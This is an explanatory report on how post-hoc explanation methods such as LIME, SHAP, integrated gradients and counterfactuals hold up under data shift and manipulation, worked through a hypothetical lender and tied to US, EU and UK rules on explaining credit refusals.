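# Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations under Data Shift and Manipulation in High-Stakes Decisions

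## How model explanations work and who relies on them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output that a separate method produces after training. Lenders, insurers, hospitals and courts use models that combine many inputs through large numbers of decision trees or numerical weights, and a person who inspects these usually cannot tell why a particular case came out as it did. Explanation methods query the model on altered copies of the case, or compute its derivatives with respect to the inputs, and condense the results into a short output, such as a list of inputs with numbers attached or a sentence about what would have changed the decision. The field that studies these methods is called explainable AI, or XAI.

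An explanation comes from a separate method, so it can fail even where the model works well. Robustness concerns how explanations hold up when the data shift, when somebody alters an input slightly, or when the provider (the organisation that runs the model and supplies its explanations) retrains the model or has a reason to mislead. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed two classes of method popular in finance and found researchers using "robustness", "sensitivity" and "stability" for overlapping ideas.

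### A lender and a rejected applicant

A hypothetical lender uses a model to score applications and approves those that reach 55 points. One applicant earns $30,000 a year and has used 90% of her credit card limit, a ratio that lenders call utilisation. She scores 20, so the lender refuses her application. US law then requires the lender to send her an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons for the refusal.

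A real credit model would have dozens of inputs, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For comparison, the lender uses a typical approved customer, who earns $50,000, has used 30% of their credit limit and scores 70. Swapping the two people's values one at a time gives four scores.

| | Utilisation 30% | Utilisation 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Income 50,000 | 70 | 50 |
| Income 30,000 | 60 | 20 |

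Low income alone costs 10 points and high utilisation alone costs 20, yet together they cost 50. The extra 20 points arise only from the combination, and any method that gives each input a single number has to decide what to do with them. If $a$ measures the income shortfall and $b$ the excess utilisation, both running from 0 for the typical customer to 1 for the applicant, the model is

$$f(a,b) = 70 - 10a - 20b - 20ab.$$

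### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's answers on altered copies of one case. The method generates copies with some of the inputs switched off, asks the model to score each copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and runs a regression. The coefficients are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model $g$ that solves

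$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ records which inputs the copy keeps, $D$ is a distance, and $\Omega$ penalises explanations with too many terms. The user has to choose the width $\sigma$, which sets how large a region around the case the method uses.

The choice of $\sigma$ changes the explanation even in the lender's tiny model. Suppose the copies are the four combinations in the table. With a very wide $\sigma$, all four count equally, and the regression gives coefficients of −20 for income and −30 for utilisation. With a very narrow $\sigma$, the copy that resembles the typical customer in both respects drops out, and the coefficients become −30 and −40. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the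 case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating how well the explanation fits the altered copies and showing the user that estimate.

### Shapley values and SHAP

A LIME coefficient is one kind of feature attribution, a list of numbers for how much each input contributed to one output. Shapley values are another, and they come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. To obtain them, start from the reference case and switch the inputs to the applicant's values one after another, noting how far each switch moves the score. Do this for every possible order and take the average. With $n$ inputs, and with $v(S)$ for the score when only the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values,

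$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Two inputs can change in only two orders. If income changes first, the score falls from 70 to 60, a loss of 10. If income changes after utilisation, the score falls from 50 to 20, a loss of 30. Income's value is the average of these changes, −20. For utilisation the two losses are 20 and 40, so its value is −30. The values add up to −50, the whole gap between the applicant and the typical customer, and the method splits the 20 points of interaction equally between the two inputs.

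Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this calculation into wide use under the name SHAP, which now covers a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values for model inputs. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values meet three conditions together: the numbers sum to the model's output, absent inputs get zero, and an input's number does not fall when its contribution grows. They also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if its weights are set by a particular formula, and they named this variant Kernel SHAP. This shortcut is useful because an exact calculation needs $2^n$ combinations for $n$ inputs, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. For ensembles of decision trees, a separate algorithm called TreeSHAP computes exact values much faster.

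The proof does not specify what it means for an input to be absent. The calculation above replaced an absent input with the typical customer's value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a two-input product to show how much attributions depend on this choice, and the same happens at the lender. If the reference is instead an approved customer who also earns 30,000 dollars but has used 30% of the limit, income contributes 0 and utilisation −40, so low income is no longer among the reasons. The model and the applicant are unchanged, and both explanations are correct for the reference used.

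In practice the reference is usually a set of cases, and SHAP software averages over it. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages only over people who share the applicant's known values, but their practical approximation assumes that inputs are independent and mixes values freely. As a result, the model can end up scoring combinations that hardly any real person has. Averaging over similar people avoids this, but it can assign credit to an input the model doesn't use because that input is correlated with one it does. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend free mixing for nearly all purposes, while Aas and colleagues argue the opposite for risk management.

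### Gradient attributions

For a differentiable model, such as a neural network, it takes less computation to use the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as each input changes. At the applicant's position, the gradient is $\partial f/\partial a = -30$ and $\partial f/\partial b = -40$. These numbers correctly describe the effect of small changes around her case, but they are not each input's share of the refusal, since they sum to −70 and the gap is only −50.

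A plain gradient can also miss an input entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat: on the flat part the gradient is zero, although the input produced the whole rise. A credit model whose penalty for missed payments stops growing after the fourth would behave in this way for somebody who had missed six. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference case $x'$ to the explained case $x$:

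$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this especially desirable when a model's score is used as a number, for instance to set insurance premiums from credit data. For the rejected applicant, the integrals are −20 and −30, the same as the Shapley values, but they match because the formula is simple. If a score equals the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs move from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients attribute the whole change to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

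### Counterfactual explanations

An attribution divides up the score without telling the applicant what would have been enough. A counterfactual explanation does so by stating what change in the inputs would have produced a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for automated decisions, with the example of a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have received it on £45,000. The usual recipe, which Mishra and colleagues write down for a model whose desired output is 1, searches for a nearby case with that output:

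$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; \big(f(x') - 1\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The distance $d$ represents the effort of getting from $x$ to $x'$. The lender's target is 55 points. The applicant can reach it by changing one input alone, either cutting utilisation from 90% to 37.5% or raising her income to about 53,300 dollars. The attributions alone do not show that matching the typical customer's income of 50,000 dollars would leave her at 50 points and still refused.

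The closer of the two routes depends on how the lender weighs a dollar of income against a percentage point of utilisation. Wachter and colleagues therefore prefer to offer several diverse counterfactuals. They also note that the smallest change is not always the most useful, since some inputs are hard or impossible for a person to alter. A change that a rejected person can make to be approved later is called recourse.

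### Faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes the model's behaviour. Stability is how little the explanation changes when somebody reruns the method, or when the input, data or model changes slightly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, gave each property a formula. Their infidelity measure takes an attribution $\Phi$, uses it to predict how the output moves when the inputs move by a random amount $I$, and averages the squared error:

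$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Their max-sensitivity measure is the largest change in the explanation within a radius $r$ of the case:

$$\text{SENS} = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|.$$

A constant explanation can have the best possible sensitivity and still have high infidelity. Suppose the lender's software attaches the same attribution to every refusal, income −50 and utilisation 0. Its sensitivity is zero, the best possible value. Its infidelity for the rejected applicant can be measured by resetting her income, her utilisation, or both to the typical customer's values, with equal probability. The true differences in score are −30, −40 and −50. The constant attribution predicts −50, 0 and −50, for an infidelity of about 667. The Shapley values predict −20, −30 and −50, for an infidelity of about 67. They cannot reach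 zero because no sum of separate effects can reproduce the interaction between income and utilisation. For this applicant, the constant attribution also adds up to the correct total, so checking the sum would not show that it is false.

Any score based only on stability has the same problem. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) define an Explanation Reliability Index as $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in an explanation under small input noise, duplicated inputs, model updates or mild data shift. An explanation that never changes has $\Delta = 0$, so its index is a perfect 1. Sengupta and colleagues offer the index as a complement to measures of faithfulness, and validators should use it that way.

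An unstable explanation is not always a bad one. If the lender's model has a sharp cut-off at 90% utilisation, applicants on either side of it should receive different explanations. That justification does not apply when an explanation changes while the case and the model stay the same, which can happen with LIME because it draws its altered copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook.

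Averaging explanations over neighbouring cases, or smoothing, makes them more stable, but the evidence on how it affects faithfulness is mixed. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing usually improved both stability and faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of explanation properties, cites work in which smoothing made gradient attributions less faithful. Sarpong and Commey offer an interpretation that fits both results, in which the conflict is between describing the model at one point and describing its average behaviour over a neighbourhood. An adverse action notice concerns one person's refusal, so the single point is surely what matters there.

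### Three kinds of shift

A model learns from past cases, which follow some joint distribution of inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$ (here, whether the borrower defaults). That distribution factors as $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ or as $P(y)P(x \mid y)$, and the types of shift differ in which factor changes.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, while the relation between inputs and outcome, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, if a lender starts to advertise at universities, its applicants may become younger and poorer, but a person with a given file is as likely to default as before.

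Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, $P(y)$, while the profile of people with each outcome, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Suppose 40% of defaulters and 10% of reliable borrowers have high utilisation. If 5% of all borrowers default, a borrower with high utilisation has about a 17% chance of defaulting. If a recession doubles the overall rate to 10% and leaves the two profiles unchanged, that chance rises to about 31%. Every borrower's odds of default rise by the same factor, so the lender can correct for the shift with a single adjustment.

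Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, and the change need not follow any such common factor. If many borrowers move their debts to instalment plans that credit bureaus do not record, low utilisation stops being a sign of low debt, but the old model will still give borrowers better scores for it.

None of these shifts changes the explanation of an old case unless the lender updates the model or the reference data. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of an input is its weight times its difference from the average, $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$. With a weight of one point per thousand dollars, an income of 30,000 contributes −20 when the average applicant earns 50,000. If covariate shift lowers the average to 40,000 and the lender refreshes its reference data, the same income contributes only −10. Under concept drift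 without retraining, the explanation still describes the model faithfully, but the model has become wrong about borrowers. Measuring faithfulness does not reveal this error because it only compares the explanation with the model.

### Who might alter an explanation

Some changes are deliberate, and what an adversary can achieve depends on which part of the process they can manipulate. In *SoK*, a systematisation of attacks on post-hoc explanations, Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish manipulation of the input, the model and the whole system, and count poisoned training data as an indirect way of manipulating the model. Manipulation of the reference data deserves a separate class because it requires no access to the model. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, also list biased sampling of the data behind an explanation as a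 separate attack. The table applies the four classes to the lender.

| What the adversary alters | Who could do it | What must stay the same to avoid notice |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Applicant, broker or data supplier | The appearance of the application |
| Model | Modelling team or outside vendor | Accuracy, or the individual decisions |
| Reference data | Whoever configures the explanation software | The apparent suitability of the comparison group |
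| Whole system | The provider | The decisions that leave the building |

Noppel and Wressnegger state these constraints precisely. An altered input must lie within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original. An altered model must either lose no more than $\epsilon$ in test accuracy or change no more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the original model's decisions. The limit on changed decisions is much stricter. Two models that each decide correctly for 90% of applicants can disagree on as many as 20% of them if their errors fall on different people, so an adversary can change many decisions and still pass a check on accuracy alone.

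Explanations are easiest to manipulate for someone who controls the whole system. Lenders ordinarily have this control because the same organisation makes the decision and writes the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger describe a provider who keeps a biased model for decisions, trains a set of unbiased substitutes, and explains each case with whichever substitute gives the most similar prediction, which researchers call fairwashing. The biased model still makes every decision, so the decisions do not change.

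Adversaries also differ in their aims. A lender that wants to hide its use of a forbidden criterion will preserve the decisions and alter the explanations. A fraudster wants to change the decision to an approval while keeping the explanation unremarkable. Some attacks alter both. To judge whether an attack on an input has succeeded, many researchers compare only neighbouring cases with the same decision, because refusals and approvals call for different explanations. Noppel and Wressnegger warn that developers who train a model to produce sensible-looking explanations may forge them by accident.

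### Who uses explanations

According to Wachter and colleagues, an explanation can help the person affected understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change next time. A rejected loan applicant needs different things from the explanation for each purpose. If the lender has recorded her income wrongly, she will probably discover the error only if the notice mentions income, so contesting the decision depends on the explanation being faithful to the model. Changing her situation takes months, and Mishra and colleagues point out that the model may have changed by the time she reapplies. She is also the least able to check the explanation, because she receives only one and cannot query the model. If every applicant received the same explanation, she would not be able to tell.

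A validator, who tests the model before and during its use, can query it thousands of times and compare explanations across cases to find faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number strongly predicted the diagnosis. This artefact would be very hard to spot in the raw data but obvious in a list of attributions. They also explained a text classifier that was right on 94% of held-out documents and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which had nothing to do with the documents' subject.

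Supervisors and outside auditors use explanations as evidence about other organizations' models, and they may have to work with whatever the provider gives them. Mishra and colleagues consider manipulated models a particular concern in finance because a bad actor could present auditors with a model that is as accurate as the real one but whose explanations conceal its bias. Courts face a related difficulty when judges consult risk models in bail decisions.

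Clinicians use explanations to decide how far to trust individual predictions. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can then compare this list with what she knows of the patient. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that highlighting the relevant part of a medical image could help a doctor compensate for a model's weaknesses. In both cases, clinicians use their own knowledge to judge whether the explanation is medically plausible. Sarpong and Commey distinguish plausibility from faithfulness because an explanation can match expert opinion perfectly while the model relies on something else.

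## Setting the requirements an explanation must meet

A validator must first establish what the law requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant, then turn each requirement into a property that a test can measure. US law, for example, requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender scored. This accuracy is close to faithfulness, and a validator can test it by resetting a stated factor and measuring how much the score changes. Stability appears in almost no legal text, so a validator who requires it is relying on an inference. The inference may be sound, but the lender is entitled to ask what supports it.

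The legal force of a requirement also matters, because a lender can face enforcement action and private lawsuits for breaching a regulation but may face no formal consequence for departing from supervisory guidance.

### Principal reasons under Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids US creditors to discriminate on grounds that now include race, sex and age. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a creditor has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A creditor that refuses credit must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The statement must be specific and indicate the principal reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes two answers that are insufficient under the regulation. One is that the refusal was based on the creditor's internal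 standards. The other is that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so a lender cannot simply tell an applicant that she scored 20 and needed 55.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which has been responsible for Regulation B since 2011, gives its official interpretation of this duty in *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is obscure, such as the age of the applicant's car.

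The duty is otherwise light. A creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Nor must it give a fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. A rejected applicant may therefore receive only the words "income" and "credit card utilisation", with no figures.

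Most of an attribution never reaches the applicant, and its numbers matter only because they determine which factors the notice names. Two quite different attributions can produce the same notice, while a tiny change can alter the notice if it reverses the order of the fourth and fifth largest factors. Max-sensitivity would miss this because it measures only changes in the numbers. A validator could get closer to what the law regulates by measuring the share of notices whose stated reasons change.

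The accuracy rule also excludes the constant attribution from the previous section. A notice that gave income as the only reason would breach the regulation because it would omit utilisation, a principal reason for this applicant's refusal.

The CFPB describes two acceptable methods for choosing reasons in credit scoring systems, but does not prescribe a method. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose an ordinary scorecard gives an applicant 10 points for income and 10 for utilisation. If applicants near the pass mark average 25 and 30, utilisation has the larger shortfall. If all applicants average 35 and 28, income does. In a model with dozens of inputs, choosing one accepted average over the other can change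 which factors are listed.

Many lenders combine a model with human judgement, so an explanation can describe the model faithfully and still be wrong about the decision. Under the same interpretation, the reasons must come from the component that the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage and a loan officer refuses her, the reasons must relate to what the officer reviewed. If her score is borderline and an officer decides, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the officer's review. A lender that refuses automatically because of a past bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as the reason. A validator who examines only the model's attributions will miss such errors, so the test has to begin by tracing how each application was decided.

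A similar problem arises when the lender's model uses a credit bureau's score as an input. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires creditors to disclose the key factors behind a credit score they used. The CFPB warns that this disclosure does not satisfy ECOA, because the factors that lowered the score may not be the reasons the lender refused credit.

### The circulars of 2022 and 2023

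The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. The first, Circular 2022-03, concerned creditors who use complex algorithms, including artificial intelligence, "in any aspect" of their credit decisions, as the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises it. The CFPB said that these creditors must still give specific reasons, and that they cannot excuse a failure to do so by saying their technology is too opaque to understand. In a footnote, it said that because post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, creditors had to be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

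In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB addressed Regulation B's sample forms, which list common reasons for refusal. It told creditors not to tick the closest reason on the list if it did not reflect the real one. If an algorithm refused an applicant because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate. A creditor that cut a customer's limit because of where she shopped could not simply cite "purchasing history". In both cases the stated reason could be loosely true but not specific enough to reveal the factor the model used.

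The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives general reasons for the whole group: the CFPB now issues guidance only where it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens, it is cutting back its enforcement, and nobody should have relied on non-binding guidance. The notice contains no argument that the circulars misread the duty to give accurate reasons. In it, the CFPB calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but its *Withdrawn Guidance* still lists Circular 2022-03 as withdrawn.

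Regulation B and its official interpretation did not change, but lenders lost the only federal document that explicitly instructed them to validate post-hoc explanations. A validator can still derive that obligation from the accuracy rule, because a lender that has never checked its explanation method has no basis for believing that its notices are accurate. The practical risk to lenders has probably fallen, since the CFPB is reducing its own enforcement. But state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and the banking regulators have overlapping powers, according to the Federal Register notice.

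### What the 2026 rule changed

The CFPB then amended Regulation B through a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under the rule, ECOA does not authorise disparate impact claims, which allege that a neutral-looking policy falls disproportionately on a protected group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and adds conditions to credit programmes that for-profit lenders design for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The rule does not address adverse action notices, so lenders must still state accurate and specific principal reasons in them.

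The new position on disparate impact may not last. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB, and NCLC, a consumer law centre, reports a lawsuit in the federal court for the District of Columbia that seeks to overturn the rule. The CFPB notes that the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under a different law, the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage lenders still have reason to measure how their models affect protected groups.

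The rule does not discuss how this change affects explanations. An outsider can show disparate impact by comparing approval rates between groups, which takes data on decisions alone. To show disparate treatment, the form of discrimination that ECOA still prohibits on the CFPB's reading, the outsider has to establish that the lender treated people differently because of a protected characteristic. Evidence about the reasons for the model's decisions then matters more, and so does a provider's ability to falsify it. This is an inference from what each claim requires, but it gives validators a good reason to test for deliberate manipulation as well as error.

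### Whether technical explanations satisfy the duty

Lenders who use SHAP or a similar method to select principal reasons can cite the CFPB's official interpretation, which gives two example methods and also accepts any other that produces substantially similar results. For a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, SHAP matches one of the examples exactly if the reference data are all applicants, because a factor's SHAP value is then the applicant's points for that factor minus the average points all applicants received for it.

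The argument weakens when factors interact. In the hypothetical lender's model, the number of points lost for low income depends on utilisation, so the applicant's income has no fixed number of points of its own. The CFPB's examples then give no definite result to compare with a new method's. SHAP still produces an answer by averaging, but the official interpretation neither approves nor rejects that way of dividing an interaction.

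*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that the text and purposes of the law require faithful reasons. It also shows that this requirement does not determine which explanations pass, because established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures it examines, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, come from work on text classifiers. Sufficiency is how much of the model's output remains when only the stated factors are kept, and comprehensiveness is how much disappears when they are removed.

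A small change to the lender's model shows the conflict. If the lender makes a single 30-point deduction for high utilisation, high total card debt or both, and a 20-point deduction for low income, an applicant with all three problems loses 50 points. One explanation could name only utilisation, and another only income.

| Stated reason | Points lost if only this problem remains | Points regained if only this problem is removed |
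|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 30 | 0 |
| Income | 20 | 20 |

Sufficiency ranks utilisation above income because utilisation alone accounts for 30 of the 50 points. Comprehensiveness ranks income above utilisation because lowering utilisation alone recovers no points while the card debt remains. Shapley values split the 30-point deduction equally between utilisation and card debt, so each gets 15 and income comes first with 20. But if the lender treated the two card measures as one factor, that factor would come first with 30.

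Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a validator must justify the choice of measure based on the setting in which the explanation will be used. They apply this to a US bank's proposed procedure for adverse action notices. The procedure compares notices of a fixed length by their average contribution under a variant of the Shapley value. The rules and purposes of disclosure support some of the procedure's choices, but others remain open. In the example above, the safest notice names all three factors, which the four-reason convention allows. A lender cannot always avoid the conflict this way, because a model with dozens of correlated inputs will often have more candidate factors than the notice has room for.

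FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation that studies financial technology, proposes a framework for machine-learning credit models in which lenders validate the reliability of each explanation technique in the context where they use it. This seems to be the right reading of current law. Regulation B does not exclude any technical explanation method, but a method is not acceptable just because it is popular or satisfies a set of axioms. The lender has to show that the reasons it sent were accurate for the decisions it made.

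### Model-risk guidance from the US bank regulators

US banks also answer to prudential supervisors, who assess whether a bank controls the risks of its models. From 2011, the main guidance was a joint document from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Practitioners call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026.

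The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, describes guidance on model development, validation, monitoring, governance and vendor products. Validation includes reviewing a model's conceptual soundness and analyzing its outcomes. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also state that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. A validator can therefore cite the guidance as good practice, but not as a requirement to run any particular test of an explanation.

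The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out sequences of actions by themselves), which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. It still covers a credit model built from decision trees, but not a language model that turns that model's attributions into a letter. American Banker criticised the agencies for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, on their own.

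The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows a recent executive order, and the term covers everything US law previously called artificial intelligence. The bulletin's framework (OCC, 2026) guides bank examiners and names credit decisions among the uses they may review. Its sixteen components include compliance, testing, documentation and auditability, and internal audit. According to a footnote, the principles in the April guidance apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, while the November framework is more applicable to those that are. A lender that scores applicants with decision trees and drafts its notices with a language model therefore has to consult both.

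Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that, under the OCC's framework, a bank may weigh explainability among other factors when it classifies the risk of a use. On compliance, the OCC observes that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, but that its complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable requirements and sets no expectations for banks.

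Critics could object that both documents neglect fair lending. The April bulletin mentions neither fair lending nor adverse action notices, and it rescinds the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, which had an appendix on compliance issues. Morrison Foerster's summary of the November framework refers to legal obligations only in general terms. ECOA binds banks whatever the model-risk guidance contains, but a bank could still follow the April principles closely, confirm that its model predicts defaults well, and never examine whether the reasons it sends to applicants are true.

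### Credit scores and explanations in EU law

European law approaches explanations through data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it permits such decisions, Article 22 usually entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) gives her access to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to have an individual decision explained.

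SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells this score to lenders. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it (case C-634/21). The Court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because the applicant could not obtain the logic of the score from the agency and the lender would not have it.

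The judgment extends the validator's test beyond the lender's model to the agency's model, which produces the score the lender uses. An attribution showing that this score accounted for most of a refusal may be perfectly faithful to the lender's model and still be almost useless to the applicant. The agency may have to explain its score, and someone has to check that this explanation is faithful to the agency's model.

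In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in using her personal data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The Court rejected both a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, and a detailed description of every step in the process.

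The Court also suggested that it might be sufficient for a company to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation. The hypothetical lender could tell its applicant that she would have reached 55 points with utilisation of 37.5% instead of 90%. A validator can verify such a statement more easily than an attribution, by submitting the changed application to the model that made the decision. However, the Court did not discuss SHAP or LIME, and reading the judgment as approval of any particular technique would overstate it.

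The judgment supports three of the properties in the table below. The words "actually applied" require accuracy, and the list of adjectives requires an explanation that people can understand. The Court also tied the right of access to the right to contest, reasoning that people cannot effectively challenge a decision without knowing its basis. Companies often invoke trade secrets to resist disclosure, but the Court held that they must then submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests. A provider should therefore expect that an outsider may compare its explanation with the underlying model.

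The new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, adds a duty specific to lending, which has applied since 20 November 2026 through national implementing laws. Under Article 18(8), a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data can ask the creditor for human intervention. This includes a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also express their views and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

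The directive applies to any assessment that involves automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The directive also affects what a validator has to check, because an employee who reviews a case using the same faulty attribution as the original notice may only repeat the error. The directive does not require an independent explanation for the reviewer, but the reviewer seems to need one to correct such mistakes.

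Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a broader right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must provide the explanation. The high-risk list in Annex III includes credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and emergency patient triage. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so it may matter more to insurers and hospitals than to consumer lenders.

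Under the Act's own timetable, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those in Annex III. The postponement covers parts of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A deployer could still argue that the right has no practical effect until the classification rules in Chapter III apply. It is safer to treat August 2026 as the operative date, particularly as a lender must be able to explain its decisions under the GDPR anyway.

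The AI Act is unusual in explicitly mentioning robustness. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But these requirements concern the system's performance, and a model can be robust in this sense while its explanations vary from one run to the next.

### The UK regulator's examples and the test of understanding

The UK GDPR requires data controllers to provide meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, has declined to write rules specific to AI. On 19 October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026), a collection of good and poor practices drawn from its supervision, industry contacts and testing programmes.

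LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) identifies three areas of focus: governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the Consumer Duty (the requirement that firms deliver good outcomes for retail customers) together with the treatment of vulnerable customers. The FCA also warned of overreliance on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). By inference, that warning applies to a lender that buys its explanation software from the vendor of its model and doesn't check the output.

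Lawyers disagree about how much the examples help. Rundle (2026) complains in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Other lawyers warn in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* of supervision and enforcement over failings that the FCA detected at more than 200 firms. Both could be right, in which case firms would face closer scrutiny against a standard they cannot state precisely. A validator can best respond by recording which property each test measures and why the firm chose it.

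The FCA's research is more useful to a validator than its examples because it tested whether people could use the explanations they were given. In the FCA's *Credit where credit is due*, researchers gave participants different explanations of algorithm-assisted credit decisions and measured how well they identified errors. More information could make participants worse at challenging mistakes. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA research note on AI's role in credit decisions* reports that participants who received more detail felt more confident in judging the algorithm's decisions, but on average judged them worse.

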